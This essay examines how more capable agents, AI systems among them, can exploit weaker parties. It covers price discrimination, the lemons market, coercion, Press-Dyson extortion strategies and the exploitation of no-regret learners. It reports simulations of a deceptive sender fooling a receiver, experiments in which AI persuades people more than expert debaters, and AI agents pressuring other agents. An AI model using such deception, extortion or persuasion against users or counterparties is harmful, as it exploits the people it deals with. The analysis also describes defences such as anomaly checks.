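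Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out every division of the surplus that extra information of this kind can produce. The buyers cannot get less than zero, the seller cannot get less than he would by charging everyone the same price, and together they cannot get more than the surplus from efficient trade. Every division within those limits results from some way of sorting the buyers into groups. In the example, the seller gets at least 1/4, the buyer gets between 0 and 1/4, and the total is at most 1/2. So information that eliminates all the waste could leave the buyer with anywhere from none to half of the surplus.

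A seller can learn more about his customers and earn no more from it. Suppose four of ten buyers would pay $1 and the other six would pay $2. If the seller charges everyone the same price, he does best at $2. He earns $12, the buyers gain nothing, and four of them go without. Suppose he then learns only that each buyer belongs to one of two groups. The first contains all four of the $1 buyers and four of the $2 buyers, and the second contains the other two. He earns $8 from the first group whether he charges $1 or $2, so he may as well charge $1. He charges the second group $2 and earns another $4. His total is still $12, but everyone now buys, and the four $2 buyers in the first group gain $1 each.

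A seller who can choose what to learn would never choose this grouping, because knowing each buyer's exact value would earn him $16. Somebody else, such as a marketplace, a regulator or the buyers' own agents, would have to control the data.

The fully informed seller takes the buyer's whole value only because he can set a final price. If he knew her value but had to haggle with her, and both were equally patient, they would split it about evenly, as in Rubinstein's model. She would then expect about 1/4, twice what she gets by keeping her value secret from a seller who sets the price. Secrecy therefore helps people most when they cannot bargain over the price.

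### How private information protects a buyer, and how it leaks

A buyer who values a good at 0.8 pays 0.5 and keeps 0.3 because the seller cannot tell her from a buyer who values it at 0.5. Economists call this gain an information rent. She needs no skill to earn it, which makes it especially useful to a weaker party. But if the seller learns that her value is in the top quarter, he charges 0.75 and she keeps only 0.05.

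A buyer with a value of 0.3, by contrast, is excluded by a price of 1/2 and would like to prove that her value is low to get a lower price. If enough buyers can prove in detail that their values are low, the seller can take silence as a sign of a high value and raise the price for everyone who stays silent. The buyer with a value of 0.8 can therefore lose her protection even if she reveals nothing.

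A capable seller can also infer how much a buyer values something from what she does, even if she says nothing. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates a buyer who walks to one of two stalls and takes an apple or an orange while a seller watches. The seller then sets prices for both fruits, and she has to buy one. Her values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the distances and the prices. If she walked 8 steps for the apple, he infers from that one choice that it is worth at least 8 to her and charges just under that.

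A buyer who foresees this inference can mislead the seller. When the apple is very close, she takes it even if she prefers oranges, so that he later charges her less for the orange. A seller who expects this trick stops treating the choice of a nearby fruit as evidence of her preference and prices both fruits the same. Alon and colleagues found that a buyer who reasons one step further can gain very little against such a seller, and suggest the benefits of deeper reasoning level off in settings like this one.

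This is mildly good news for the weaker side, which in this game can spoil the other side's inference by staying only about one step ahead of it. But the game has one choice, two fruits and a seller with no other data. A long purchase history is much harder to fake, and a buyer who would have to make dozens of unwanted purchases may prefer to pay the higher price.

Conversation can also reveal preferences. The agents in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* made poor use of the preferences they inferred, so people may currently be protected from such agents partly by this weakness. Having private information doesn't guarantee a large share of the surplus either. In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, the buyers were better informed but still often got less than half.

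### Reasoning about the other side's reasoning

The fruit buyer and seller differ in how many steps they think ahead about each other. Game theorists describe such differences with a cognitive hierarchy, a model that Camerer, Ho and Chong introduced in 2004. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, such as choosing at random. A level-*k* player believes that the others reason at lower levels and picks the best reply to that mix. In the form that *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) gives, the weight a level-*k* player puts on an opponent of level *h* is

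*g*ₖ(*h*) = *f*(*h*) / [*f*(0) + … + *f*(*k* − 1)], where *f*(*h*) = e^(−τ) τ^*h* / *h*!

and τ sets the average depth of reasoning. With τ at 1.6, an estimate often used for people, a level-2 player thinks that 38 per cent of opponents are at level 0 and 62 per cent at level 1. She gives no weight to the possibility that an opponent reasons as deeply as she does, or more deeply.

An opponent who reasons at a deeper level can exploit this. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates a repeated ultimatum game with a stricter hierarchy, in which each agent models only the level directly below its own. In each of twelve rounds, a sender offers a receiver part of one unit of money, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered, and if she refuses, both get nothing.

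The receiver in the simulation knows of two types of sender. A responsive sender starts near zero, offers more after a refusal and less after an acceptance, and never exceeds a fixed limit. The receiver does best against this sender by refusing until the offers stop improving. A random sender picks each offer at random and ignores her replies, so she should accept every offer. She uses the offers to update her beliefs about which type she faces.

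A sender who reasons more deeply can simulate all of this, so he pretends to make offers at random. He opens with a fairly generous offer, which a responsive sender would rarely make. Once the receiver is convinced, he drops to low offers, and she accepts them because she thinks refusing is pointless. Depending on his limit, he keeps 40 to 70 per cent more than she expects.

The receiver never detects the deceiver, even though she updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. A truly random sender is exactly as likely to produce twelve offers of 0.1 as any other particular sequence, just as a fair coin is as likely to land heads twelve times in a row as to produce any other exact series of twelve flips. A run of low offers therefore doesn't count against the random sender in her calculation. She also can't add the deceiver to the types of sender she considers, because his plan contains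 a complete model of her. To model him, she would need to model herself, including her attempt to model him.

The receiver can still notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues gave her two checks that don't require her to understand the trick. One uses a file-compression program to test whether the offers look like typical output from each kind of sender she knows. A dozen identical offers compress much better than random ones usually do. The other compares her earnings with what she should have earned. Random offers average 0.5, so twelve should bring her about 6 units, but twelve offers of 0.2 bring only 2.4. If no kind of sender she knows passes both checks, she refuses every later offer.

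Refusing also costs her money, but the threat works because the deceiver can predict that she will carry it out. To avoid detection, he has to vary his offers and let her earn close to what a random sender would have given her. With one pair of settings, the ratio of his total reward to hers fell by more than 40 per cent.

A lower ratio can still leave her with less reward. Strict checks also flag senders who really are random. These senders never react to a refusal, so she gives up good offers for nothing. Against one deceiver, some settings cut her own reward by more than half. Another deceiver, who wanted to keep at least half of every unit, mostly stopped making offers she could accept. The defence limits how much a deceiver takes but never reveals who he is. A deceiver who knows the checks can stay just within them, so the best settings against one opponent are poor against another.

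Thinking more deeply also has risks. A companion study, *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024), paired simpler senders with a receiver who reasoned deeply enough to detect the deceiver. She needed five rounds on average to recognise a truly random sender, compared with two for the shallower receiver. She did worse against the responsive sender. His low offers did not match what she expected from a schemer, so she took him for a random sender and accepted them. She never refused an offer, although one refusal would have got her a better one.

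These simulations use a few hand-built types, so their percentages are weak evidence about people or language models. Still, they suggest that a weaker party can protect itself by tracking whether it earns what it was led to expect and leaving if it doesn't, even when it can't explain the shortfall.

### Persuasion by AI systems and by experts

The deceptive sender changed the receiver's beliefs only through his offers. Agents that use language can change beliefs much more directly, and the best evidence of how well they do it is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text chat for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned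 them to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a neutral chat on another topic, and did not tell them whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, prompted to persuade by giving information.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to former world debating champions. They included winners of a persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people, and professional canvassers who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations. The best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The table shows each group's effect compared with the neutral chat.

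| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In about eight hours of coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

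Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's lead. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The researchers did not vary the number of claims separately, so the exact mechanism is still unknown. But the AI's loss of its lead under these limits suggests that a marketplace could protect weaker parties, without requiring anything of them, by limiting how much an agent may write and how fast.

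In the fourth experiment, people who had earned a £1 bonus could give any part of it to Save the Children after a chat with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The effects of the policy conversations had mostly worn off when the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect. Temporary persuasion can still work in a sale, because the buyer only has to stay persuaded until they have paid.

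The experiments show that a leading AI system can move strangers' beliefs in text more than the most skilled people the researchers could recruit. The AI's lead over the human persuaders was 7.0 points among people at the lower quartile of prior knowledge and 5.4 at the upper quartile, so knowing the subject helped them only a little. These experiments do not measure exploitation, because the people who changed their minds about a policy lost nothing by it and, unlike a buyer, had no opposing interest to defend. Someone who learns true and relevant facts from a persuasive agent may be better off.

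### When it pays to make claims verifiable

A better-informed party can lose more than it gains from its knowledge, because people who expect it to exploit them can refuse to deal. The standard account is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which uses used cars as its main example. In a simple version, only the owner knows a car's quality *q*, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The car is worth *q* to its owner and 1.5*q* to a buyer, so every sale would create a surplus.

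Each car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell. The average car on offer is therefore worth *p*/2 to its owner and 0.75*p* to a buyer, which is less than the price. This holds at every price, so nobody buys, even though both sides could gain from trade. Trade fails without any cheating, because buyers know that owners know more about the cars than they do. The owner of the best car loses the most.

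The owner of the best car gains by proving its quality. If proof is free, he provides it, which lowers the average quality of the cars without proof. The owner of the next-best car then has a reason to do the same, and so on until only the worst car is left. In a lecture quoted in Athenarium's *Cars and lemons*, the economist David Autor says the difference from Akerlof's market is "whether or not there is a credible disclosure mechanism", along with what disclosure costs. If a reliable inspection costs 0.1 and an owner can then charge the full 1.5*q* that the car is worth to the buyer, he gains 0.5*q* − 0.1, so he pays for an inspection if *q* is above 0.2. If he has to split the gain from the sale equally with the buyer, he pays for one only if *q* is above 0.4.

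The same reasoning applies to knowledge of the buyer's preferences. Suppose a buyer must visit the earlier seller, who knows each buyer's exact value, before she sees the price, and the visit takes time that she values at 0.05. She expects him to take her whole gain, so she stays at home and he earns nothing. If he could prove that everyone pays the same price, his best price would be 0.475, and he would earn about 0.23 per potential buyer. A stronger agent can therefore profit by promising not to use what it knows, if the weaker side can check that it keeps the promise.

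That incentive disappears when the weaker side doesn't see the danger. Suppose a lie earns a seller *g* once, and that with probability *q* the customer finds out and never comes back. If each later deal would earn him *m* and his discount factor is δ, honesty pays only if

*g* ≤ *qm*δ/(1 − δ).

If a seller earns $10 a deal and has a discount factor of 0.9, the later deals are worth $90 to him. If customers always find out when he lies, he does best to avoid any lie that earns less than $90. If they find out one time in ten, he gains from every lie that earns more than $9.

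Detection rates may well be that low. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* reports that people are generally poor at spotting deception and that, on one theory, they assume by default that others are truthful. In the persuasion experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People were just as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. An agent with such an audience loses few customers by being wrong, so it has little reason to obtain proof of its claims.

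The chain of disclosure also depends on buyers treating a seller's silence as a bad sign. A buyer who assumes that a car without an inspection report is average will overpay for it, so owners of bad cars can profit by keeping quiet. Even a suspicious buyer can't punish a silent seller by walking away if she has to make the purchase.

Some claims are also impractical to prove. A mechanic can inspect a car in an hour, but a customer cannot easily check that an agent ignored her purchase history when it quoted her a price. She might need an outside auditor with access to the agent's software, and she would have to trust the auditor.

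Even perfect proof of a car's quality restores only the surplus from trade, without guaranteeing the buyer a share of it. An owner who has shown that his car is sound, and who also knows what it is worth to the buyer, can still charge her that full value, 1.5*q*. She then gets the car he described but is no better off than if she had not bought it.

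## Threats and extortion

The car owner who knows exactly how much the car is worth to his buyer could take more than her whole gain from the sale if he could make her lose money by walking away. Suppose the car is worth $6,000 to her, and he threatens to tell her bank a lie that would cost her $1,000 if she refuses to buy. She is then better off paying any price up to $7,000 than refusing, and at $7,000 she ends up $1,000 worse off than if she had never met him.

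Coercion works by threats or force. Force acts on a person directly, as when a guard locks her in, while a threat leaves the choice to her but makes refusing worse. As Kiener explains in *Coercion*, coercion can make consent invalid. Its victim therefore has a complaint even if nobody can agree on what a fair price would have been.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Most of the modern debate about coercion follows a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, he held that one party coerces another out of doing something by announcing a consequence that makes it less attractive. The other party must find the announcement credible and hold back partly to avoid the consequence. On this account, a robber does not coerce a victim who defies him and takes the beating, although she may end up worse off than one who paid.

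Threats and offers have the same form. A robber will hurt a passer-by if and only if she keeps her money, and a travel agent will withhold a holiday if and only if the customer keeps his money. To tell the two apart, philosophers compare the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline of what normally happens. If that outcome is worse than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. The robber is therefore making a threat, because people normally keep both their money and their health, while the travel agent is making an offer, because people don't normally get free holidays.

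But "normally" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every day and proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick suggested using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the slave owner's proposal a threat. Wertheimer instead called a proposal a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, and said it coerces him only if he has no reasonable choice but to give in.

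These accounts disagree about a sole supplier. Suppose a factory has long paid $40 for a valve that only one firm makes, and each valve is worth $100 to the factory. The firm now says it will stop deliveries unless the factory pays $90. If the contract runs until December, the firm owes the factory valves at $40, so the proposal is a threat by either baseline. Whether it coerces the factory in Wertheimer's sense depends on whether the factory has enough valves in stock to keep working while it sues.

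Suppose the firm's contract to supply the factory at $40 ended last week, and the firm now demands $90. By Nozick's rule this is a threat, because the factory expected to go on paying $40 and prefers that baseline. For Wertheimer it is only an offer, provided the firm has no duty to keep supplying. A lecture handout, *Coercion* (2026), gives Harry Frankfurt's objection to Nozick's baseline, which is that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but has only made them a poorer offer. Nozick's rule also has the odd result that demanding $90 is a threat to an existing customer but not to a new one.

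David Zimmerman also asked how the customer came to have no alternative. He imagined a destitute person on an island who accepts work for very low pay. If the employer has stopped her from building a boat, Zimmerman thought, the offer is coercive, because the right baseline is what she could have had without his interference. By this test, if the valve maker paid its rivals to leave the market, it coerces the factory.

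Zimmerman's question of whether one party prevented the other from going elsewhere matters for unequal parties because the more capable one can often remove the other's alternatives beforehand. The question is harder to apply when a firm is the only supplier left because it made better valves than its rivals. It is a stretch to say that this firm prevented a factory from buying elsewhere.

How much the firm can take depends less on whether it is making a threat or an offer than on how much the factory would lose by refusing. A factory that can go back to its old process will never pay more than $100 a valve. But one that has scrapped its old machines to use the new valve may pay more than that to stay open, even if the firm is only making an offer.

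### What makes a threat work

Suppose a threatener demands an amount *D* and can do harm worth *H* to the target. The target thinks that the harm will follow with probability *p* if he refuses and with probability *q* if he pays. He does better to pay if

*D* < (*p* − *q*)*H*.

If the harm is $1,000 and he puts the two probabilities at 0.5 and 0.1, he should pay any demand below $400.

The value of *p* depends on whether the threatener would act. Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat costs her something and no longer gets her the money, so a threatener who thinks only about this target would not do it. She has a reason to go ahead if others are watching. If carrying out the threat costs her $200 and convinces ten later targets to pay $50 each, she gains $300 overall. In one scenario from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), a man presses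 a mayor for a city contract, and the text states what it would cost him to have a private investigator dig up dirt.

A bluff works as well as a real threat if the target believes it. Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that a credible bluff is likely to be a worse wrong than a false warning about some other danger.

Greater capability clearly helps an agent meet some of these conditions. More resources usually let it do more harm with less effort, as with a program that can post a thousand false reviews in a minute. Persuasive skill helps it convince the target, and the leading AI systems are already more persuasive than expert debaters. It is less certain that capability makes a threat more credible. By Schelling's argument, a clever threatener may be less convincing than a stubborn one, since everybody expects her to reconsider after a refusal. She can get around this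 if she can bind herself in advance, for example by delegating the decision to software that the target can inspect and that she can't override.

The target's capability also affects whether a threat works. A shrewd target may recognise a bluff, and one who doesn't understand the threat won't respond to it. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), AI agents put pressure on other AI agents that had to approve or reject something. The threatened agents named the coercion in 80 per cent of their rejections and wrote in 77 per cent that it had no bearing on their assessment. A weaker party can also extort a stronger one, since a blackmailer may need only one secret.

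Promises need the same credibility as threats. A blackmailer who could sell the photographs anyway has a high *q*, and a victim who expects this has little reason to pay. The same problem arises in honest trade, where Thomas Hobbes argued that whoever performs first under a contract has no assurance that the other side will follow unless some power can punish a breach. A device that lets an agent bind itself to keep its promises would therefore often let it bind itself to carry out its threats.

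### How an extortion strategy works

An extortion strategy in a repeated game enforces unequal gains without any explicit threat. The other side's best reply gives the extorter a fixed multiple of the other side's gains. Press and Dyson (2012) derived such strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player gets 1 a round if both always defect. Suppose the extorter wants her gain above 1 a round to be three times the target's. She looks only at the previous round and cooperates in the next one with the probability shown in the last column.

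| Last round (extorter, target) | Extorter's gain over 1 | Target's gain over 1 | Extorter's gain minus 3 × target's | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Cooperated, defected | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Defected, cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Defected, defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column starts with the probabilities for a player who always repeats her own last move, which are 1 after cooperating and 0 after defecting, and adds 1/26 of the number in the fourth column. Press and Dyson's method allows any positive fraction up to 1/13, and 1/26 is the midpoint of that range. A larger fraction would make the second probability negative.

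Press and Dyson prove with determinants that this enforces the ratio, but a simpler argument gives the same result. Over a long game, the extorter switches from cooperating to defecting as often as she switches back, give or take one. Her departures from simply repeating her last move must therefore cancel out on average. Each departure is 1/26 of her gain minus three times his, so that quantity must also average zero. If *s*ₓ is the extorter's average score and *s*ᵧ the target's, then

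*s*ₓ − 1 = 3(*s*ᵧ − 1).

The relation holds however the target plays, even if he changes his strategy every round or remembers the whole game. Press and Dyson also prove that a longer memory gives him no advantage over an opponent who remembers only one round. The strategy therefore works against targets who are cleverer than the extorter in most respects.

The target can still choose how much both players earn. Every point he adds to his own average adds three to the extorter's, and he earns the most by always cooperating. Only the first and third rows of the table then occur. If the extorter cooperates in a fraction *f* of rounds, her switches from cooperating to defecting balance her switches back when (2/13)*f* = (7/26)(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 7/11. The target then averages 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91, and the extorter averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11, or about 3.73, which is more than the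 3 she would get from mutual cooperation.

She can also choose a factor χ other than 3. If the target always cooperates, she gets (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and he gets (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ).

| Extortion factor | Extorter's score | Target's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 5.53 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 5.44 |
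| No limit | 4.33 | 1.00 | 5.33 |

A higher extortion factor gives the extorter more but gives the target less reason to cooperate. At a factor of 10, the target gains only 0.31 per round over mutual defection, and mild resentment could outweigh that gain.

"Extortion" is a strong word for this. A target who gives in always gets more than 1, his security level, so he has accepted an offer if the baseline is mutual defection, and has been threatened only if the baseline is steady mutual cooperation. As with the valve maker whose contract has ended, whether this is coercion depends on whether the extorter owed the target her cooperation.

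### When the target understands the game

One of the two kinds of target that Press and Dyson describe adjusts his play to raise his own score without considering why the extorter plays as she does. In their simulations with an extortion factor of 5, every such target ended up cooperating fully, though they did not prove that this always happens. Against such a target, the extorter can leave her strategy running unattended.

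The other kind of player realises that she chose her strategy and could change it. For him the repeated game becomes an ultimatum game, in which he can accept or refuse her division. To reject a factor of 3, he defects, which brings both players down to 1 a round. He loses 0.91 a round and she loses 2.73, but he hopes she'll lower the factor.

Refusing to give in can work only if the extorter is watching and can change her mind. If she has already fixed her strategy and left, the target gains nothing by refusing, even if he understands the game. A less flexible extorter is therefore harder to resist, like Schelling's buyer who has made it too expensive for himself to pay more.

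The same mathematics can support cooperation. A player who cooperates with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after the four outcomes in the first table fixes the other player's average score at 2, whatever the other does. Other probabilities can fix it anywhere from 1 to 3. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an online discussion of the paper, Press suggested that two players who both know this could make an enforceable treaty. Each would set the other's score to 3 and lower it for a time if the other cheated.

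### People against extortionate programs

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested these strategies on 60 biology students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against a computer program, for payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0 euro cents. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that they were playing a program.

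Two of the programs were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous. When scores fell below the 30 cents paid for mutual cooperation, the generous program's shortfall was 3 or 1.5 times the student's. In theory, students would do best against all four programs by always cooperating.

Both extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but they earned less than the generous programs did. The extorters averaged 19.2 cents a round (factor 3) and 20.8 cents (factor 1.5), while the generous programs averaged 23.7 and 23.5. The students' pay works out to about 13 cents a round against the factor 3 extorter and 28 against the most generous program. Students cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds with extorters and 67.7 per cent with generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extorters never cooperated, compared with one in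 30 of those facing generous programs.

If the students had always cooperated with the strong extorter, they would have earned about 19 cents a round and the program about 37. By not always cooperating, they gave up about 6 cents a round and cost the program about 18. Hilbe and colleagues estimated that cooperating 10 per cent less often lowered the program's earnings by 2.9 cents a round and the student's by 1.1.

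The students may have refused out of a sense of fairness, or they may not have had time to learn which choices earned them the most. Hilbe and colleagues favour the fairness explanation, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating. More than half the participants also said that equality had affected their decisions. But a generous program opens by cooperating and never defects after mutual cooperation, which probably makes it easier to learn that cooperating earns more.

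A later experiment suggests that refusal depends on the circumstances. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), people played for longer and knew that their opponent was a computer. Once they had learned the game, they cooperated about as much with extorters as with generous programs. By the end, more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have got from mutual cooperation. Both changes would lead people to give in, since there is little point in punishing a machine that feels no shame. This puts people who deal with automated agents at a disadvantage, because they will often know that they are dealing with a machine.

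### Why extorters do badly against each other

If both players use a factor of 3, each one's gain must be three times the other's, and therefore nine times itself. This is possible only if both gains are zero, so both players get 1 a round. This happens because, as the table of probabilities shows, neither player ever cooperates again after a round in which both defect.

Extorters do badly against each other, which is a serious weakness when successful strategies spread, because extorters then meet each other more often. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that extortion does very well in head-to-head contests but poorly in large evolving populations, where generous strategies replace it. In an earlier tournament they ran, an extortionate strategy won many of its matches but had a low total score, while a generous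 strategy had a high total score despite winning few matches.

In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) likewise found that extortionate strategies evolve into less coercive ones. Extorters might avoid this by recognising and cooperating with each other, but Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived because opponents would evolve to defeat the recognition.

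*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) reports that extortion is more likely to succeed when the two players come from separate populations, because extorters then never play each other. Hosts and the microbes that live inside them are one example. Employers and workers are similarly separate, as are large platforms and the small shops that sell through them.

Extortion works mainly between unequal parties, but the inequality can be in how quickly they change strategy as well as in intelligence. Hilbe and colleagues note that successful extorters have to stick to their strategy or change it more slowly than their opponents do. A shop that adjusts its prices every hour to a platform's fixed rules may be the better learner and still be extorted. The more capable side has both advantages when it also sets the rules.

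### Refusal and costly punishment

A target can gain by refusing an extorter. Suppose 100 rounds remain and the target, who faces an extortion factor of 3, defects for the first ten. He loses about 9 points by doing so. If the extorter then switches to even terms, the target gains 1.09 points in each of the other 90 rounds, or about 98 points. Defecting for ten rounds is therefore worth trying if he thinks the chance that the extorter will switch is more than about 9 per cent.

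He may also get better terms by committing himself first. If he will cooperate fully at a factor of 1.5 but defect at anything higher, an extorter who knows this does best by accepting 1.5. She then gets 3.31 and he gets 2.54, compared with 1 each if she insists on more. *Outlearning extortioners* similarly argues that unbending strategies can lead to fairness and cooperation.

*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try to extort each other. They succeeded only where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the other games, their attempts only caused cooperation to break down.

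Refusal fails when the extorter can replace whoever refuses. *Extortion* (Milinski, 2021) reviews an experiment in which one player acted as an employer and played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two employees. In one version, the employer could, every ten rounds, replace one employee with a third person who had been earning nothing. Almost half of the employers in that version became extorters, compared with one in the version without replacement.

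*Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* reports that, in the version with replacement, the 13 extorting employers earned 27.1 cents and the 16 others earned 22.1. Employees earned 16.1 cents under an extorter and 22.1 under the others. The researchers classified employers by how they played rather than assigning them to extort, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the effect of replacement itself is large, because an employee who defects to punish the employer risks earning nothing for the next ten rounds, while the employer carries on with someone else. If all three employees refused together, the employer would have nobody to replace them with.

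Refusal can also fail when the extorter has something to gain outside the game. Milinski describes another experiment in which one player in each pair could earn a bonus by finishing ahead. Generous play prevailed without the bonus, but players who could earn it often turned to extortion. In all but one group, they cooperated less as the game went on, although their partners were punishing them at a cost to themselves. Someone acting for others may have a similar incentive. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports that people voted for representatives who mainly pursued their own group's success. For the same reason, a person choosing an AI agent might prefer one that extorts.

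A target loses more by refusing when the threat is of real harm. The target of an extortion strategy who refuses still gets 1 a round, but a shopkeeper who defies a threat to burn down his shop may lose the shop. A policy of never paying can protect him if the threatener knows about it beforehand, since she would then run the risks of arson and get nothing. But he has to convince her before she makes the threat, and if his family lives off the shop, she has good reason to think he would pay.

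## Exploiting an opponent whose behaviour can be predicted

A shopkeeper who never pays extortion money is safe only if the arsonist can predict that he will refuse. In many other dealings, being predictable is a disadvantage. An opponent who knows how a party makes her choices can arrange the situation so that she chooses badly, without threatening her or knowing what she wants. Software that learns by a published method is especially vulnerable, because anyone can look up the method.

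### Learning without regret

Many programs make the same kind of decision thousands of times and learn from the results. Advertisers, for example, use them to bid for space on search pages. Computer scientists judge such a program by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by repeating the single best choice in every round. Suppose a street trader sells either umbrellas or ice cream each day and earns $9,000 over 100 days. She would have earned $8,000 by selling only umbrellas and $9,400 by selling only ice cream, so her regret is $400, or $4 a day.

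In symbols, if option *i* would have earned *r*(*i*, *t*) in round *t*, and the program chose option *c*ₜ, its regret after *T* rounds is

maxᵢ Σₜ *r*(*i*, *t*) − Σₜ *r*(*c*ₜ, *t*).

A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the other side does. Many standard algorithms achieve this by keeping a running total of what each option would have earned so far and almost never choosing one whose total is well behind the best. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) calls these algorithms mean-based and shows how a seller can exploit a buyer who uses one. The result has some practical interest because the paper cites evidence that bidding on the search engine Bing is largely consistent with no-regret learning.

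### A seller who starts by giving the goods away

Suppose, as in an example by Braverman and colleagues, that a seller offers the same buyer an item in each of 600 rounds. Each item is worth 25 cents to her with probability 1/2, 50 cents with probability 1/4 and $1 with probability 1/4, and only she knows its value. If the seller keeps the same price throughout, he can expect to earn at most $150. He can expect that much at 25 cents, where she always buys, at 50 cents, where she buys half the time, or at $1, where she buys a quarter of the time.

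The seller instead lets her bid either $1 or nothing. A bid of $1 gets her the item free in the first 300 rounds and for $1 in the last 300. For each of her three values, the buyer keeps a running total of what she would have earned by bidding $1 in every round so far if the item had always had that value to her. She keeps bidding $1 until the total for her current value falls to zero, which is what she would have earned by bidding nothing.

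| Value of the item to her | Running total after 300 free rounds | Change per round at a price of $1 | When she stops buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | $75 | −75 cents | After 100 paid rounds |
| 50 cents | $150 | −50 cents | After 300 paid rounds, when the game ends |
| $1 | $300 | 0 | Never |

In the first 100 paid rounds she always buys, so the seller earns $100. In the other 200 she buys only when the item is worth at least 50 cents to her, which is half the time, and he earns another $100. His total of $200 is a third more than he could earn with any fixed price.

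The buyer has repeatedly paid $1 for items worth 25 or 50 cents to her, yet she has no regret, because regret compares her only with someone who makes the same choice throughout. Across the rounds when the item was worth 50 cents, for example, she earned nothing, and she would also have earned nothing by always bidding or by never bidding. A buyer who took the free items and left after round 300 would have gained $150 on average, whereas she gains $75.

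With more bids to choose from, the seller can do better still. He staggers the free and expensive periods so that she always finds some bid with a good record, buys in every round and ends with almost nothing. Braverman and colleagues prove that for any ε above zero, he can earn at least

(1 − ε) × *T* × (the item's average value to her),

minus an amount that becomes negligible as the number of rounds *T* grows. In the example that comes close to the full $300. The same auction works whatever her values are, so the seller can plan it before the first round and need not learn anything about her preferences. The fully informed seller who took a buyer's whole gain had to know what each item was worth to her. This one has to know only how she learns.

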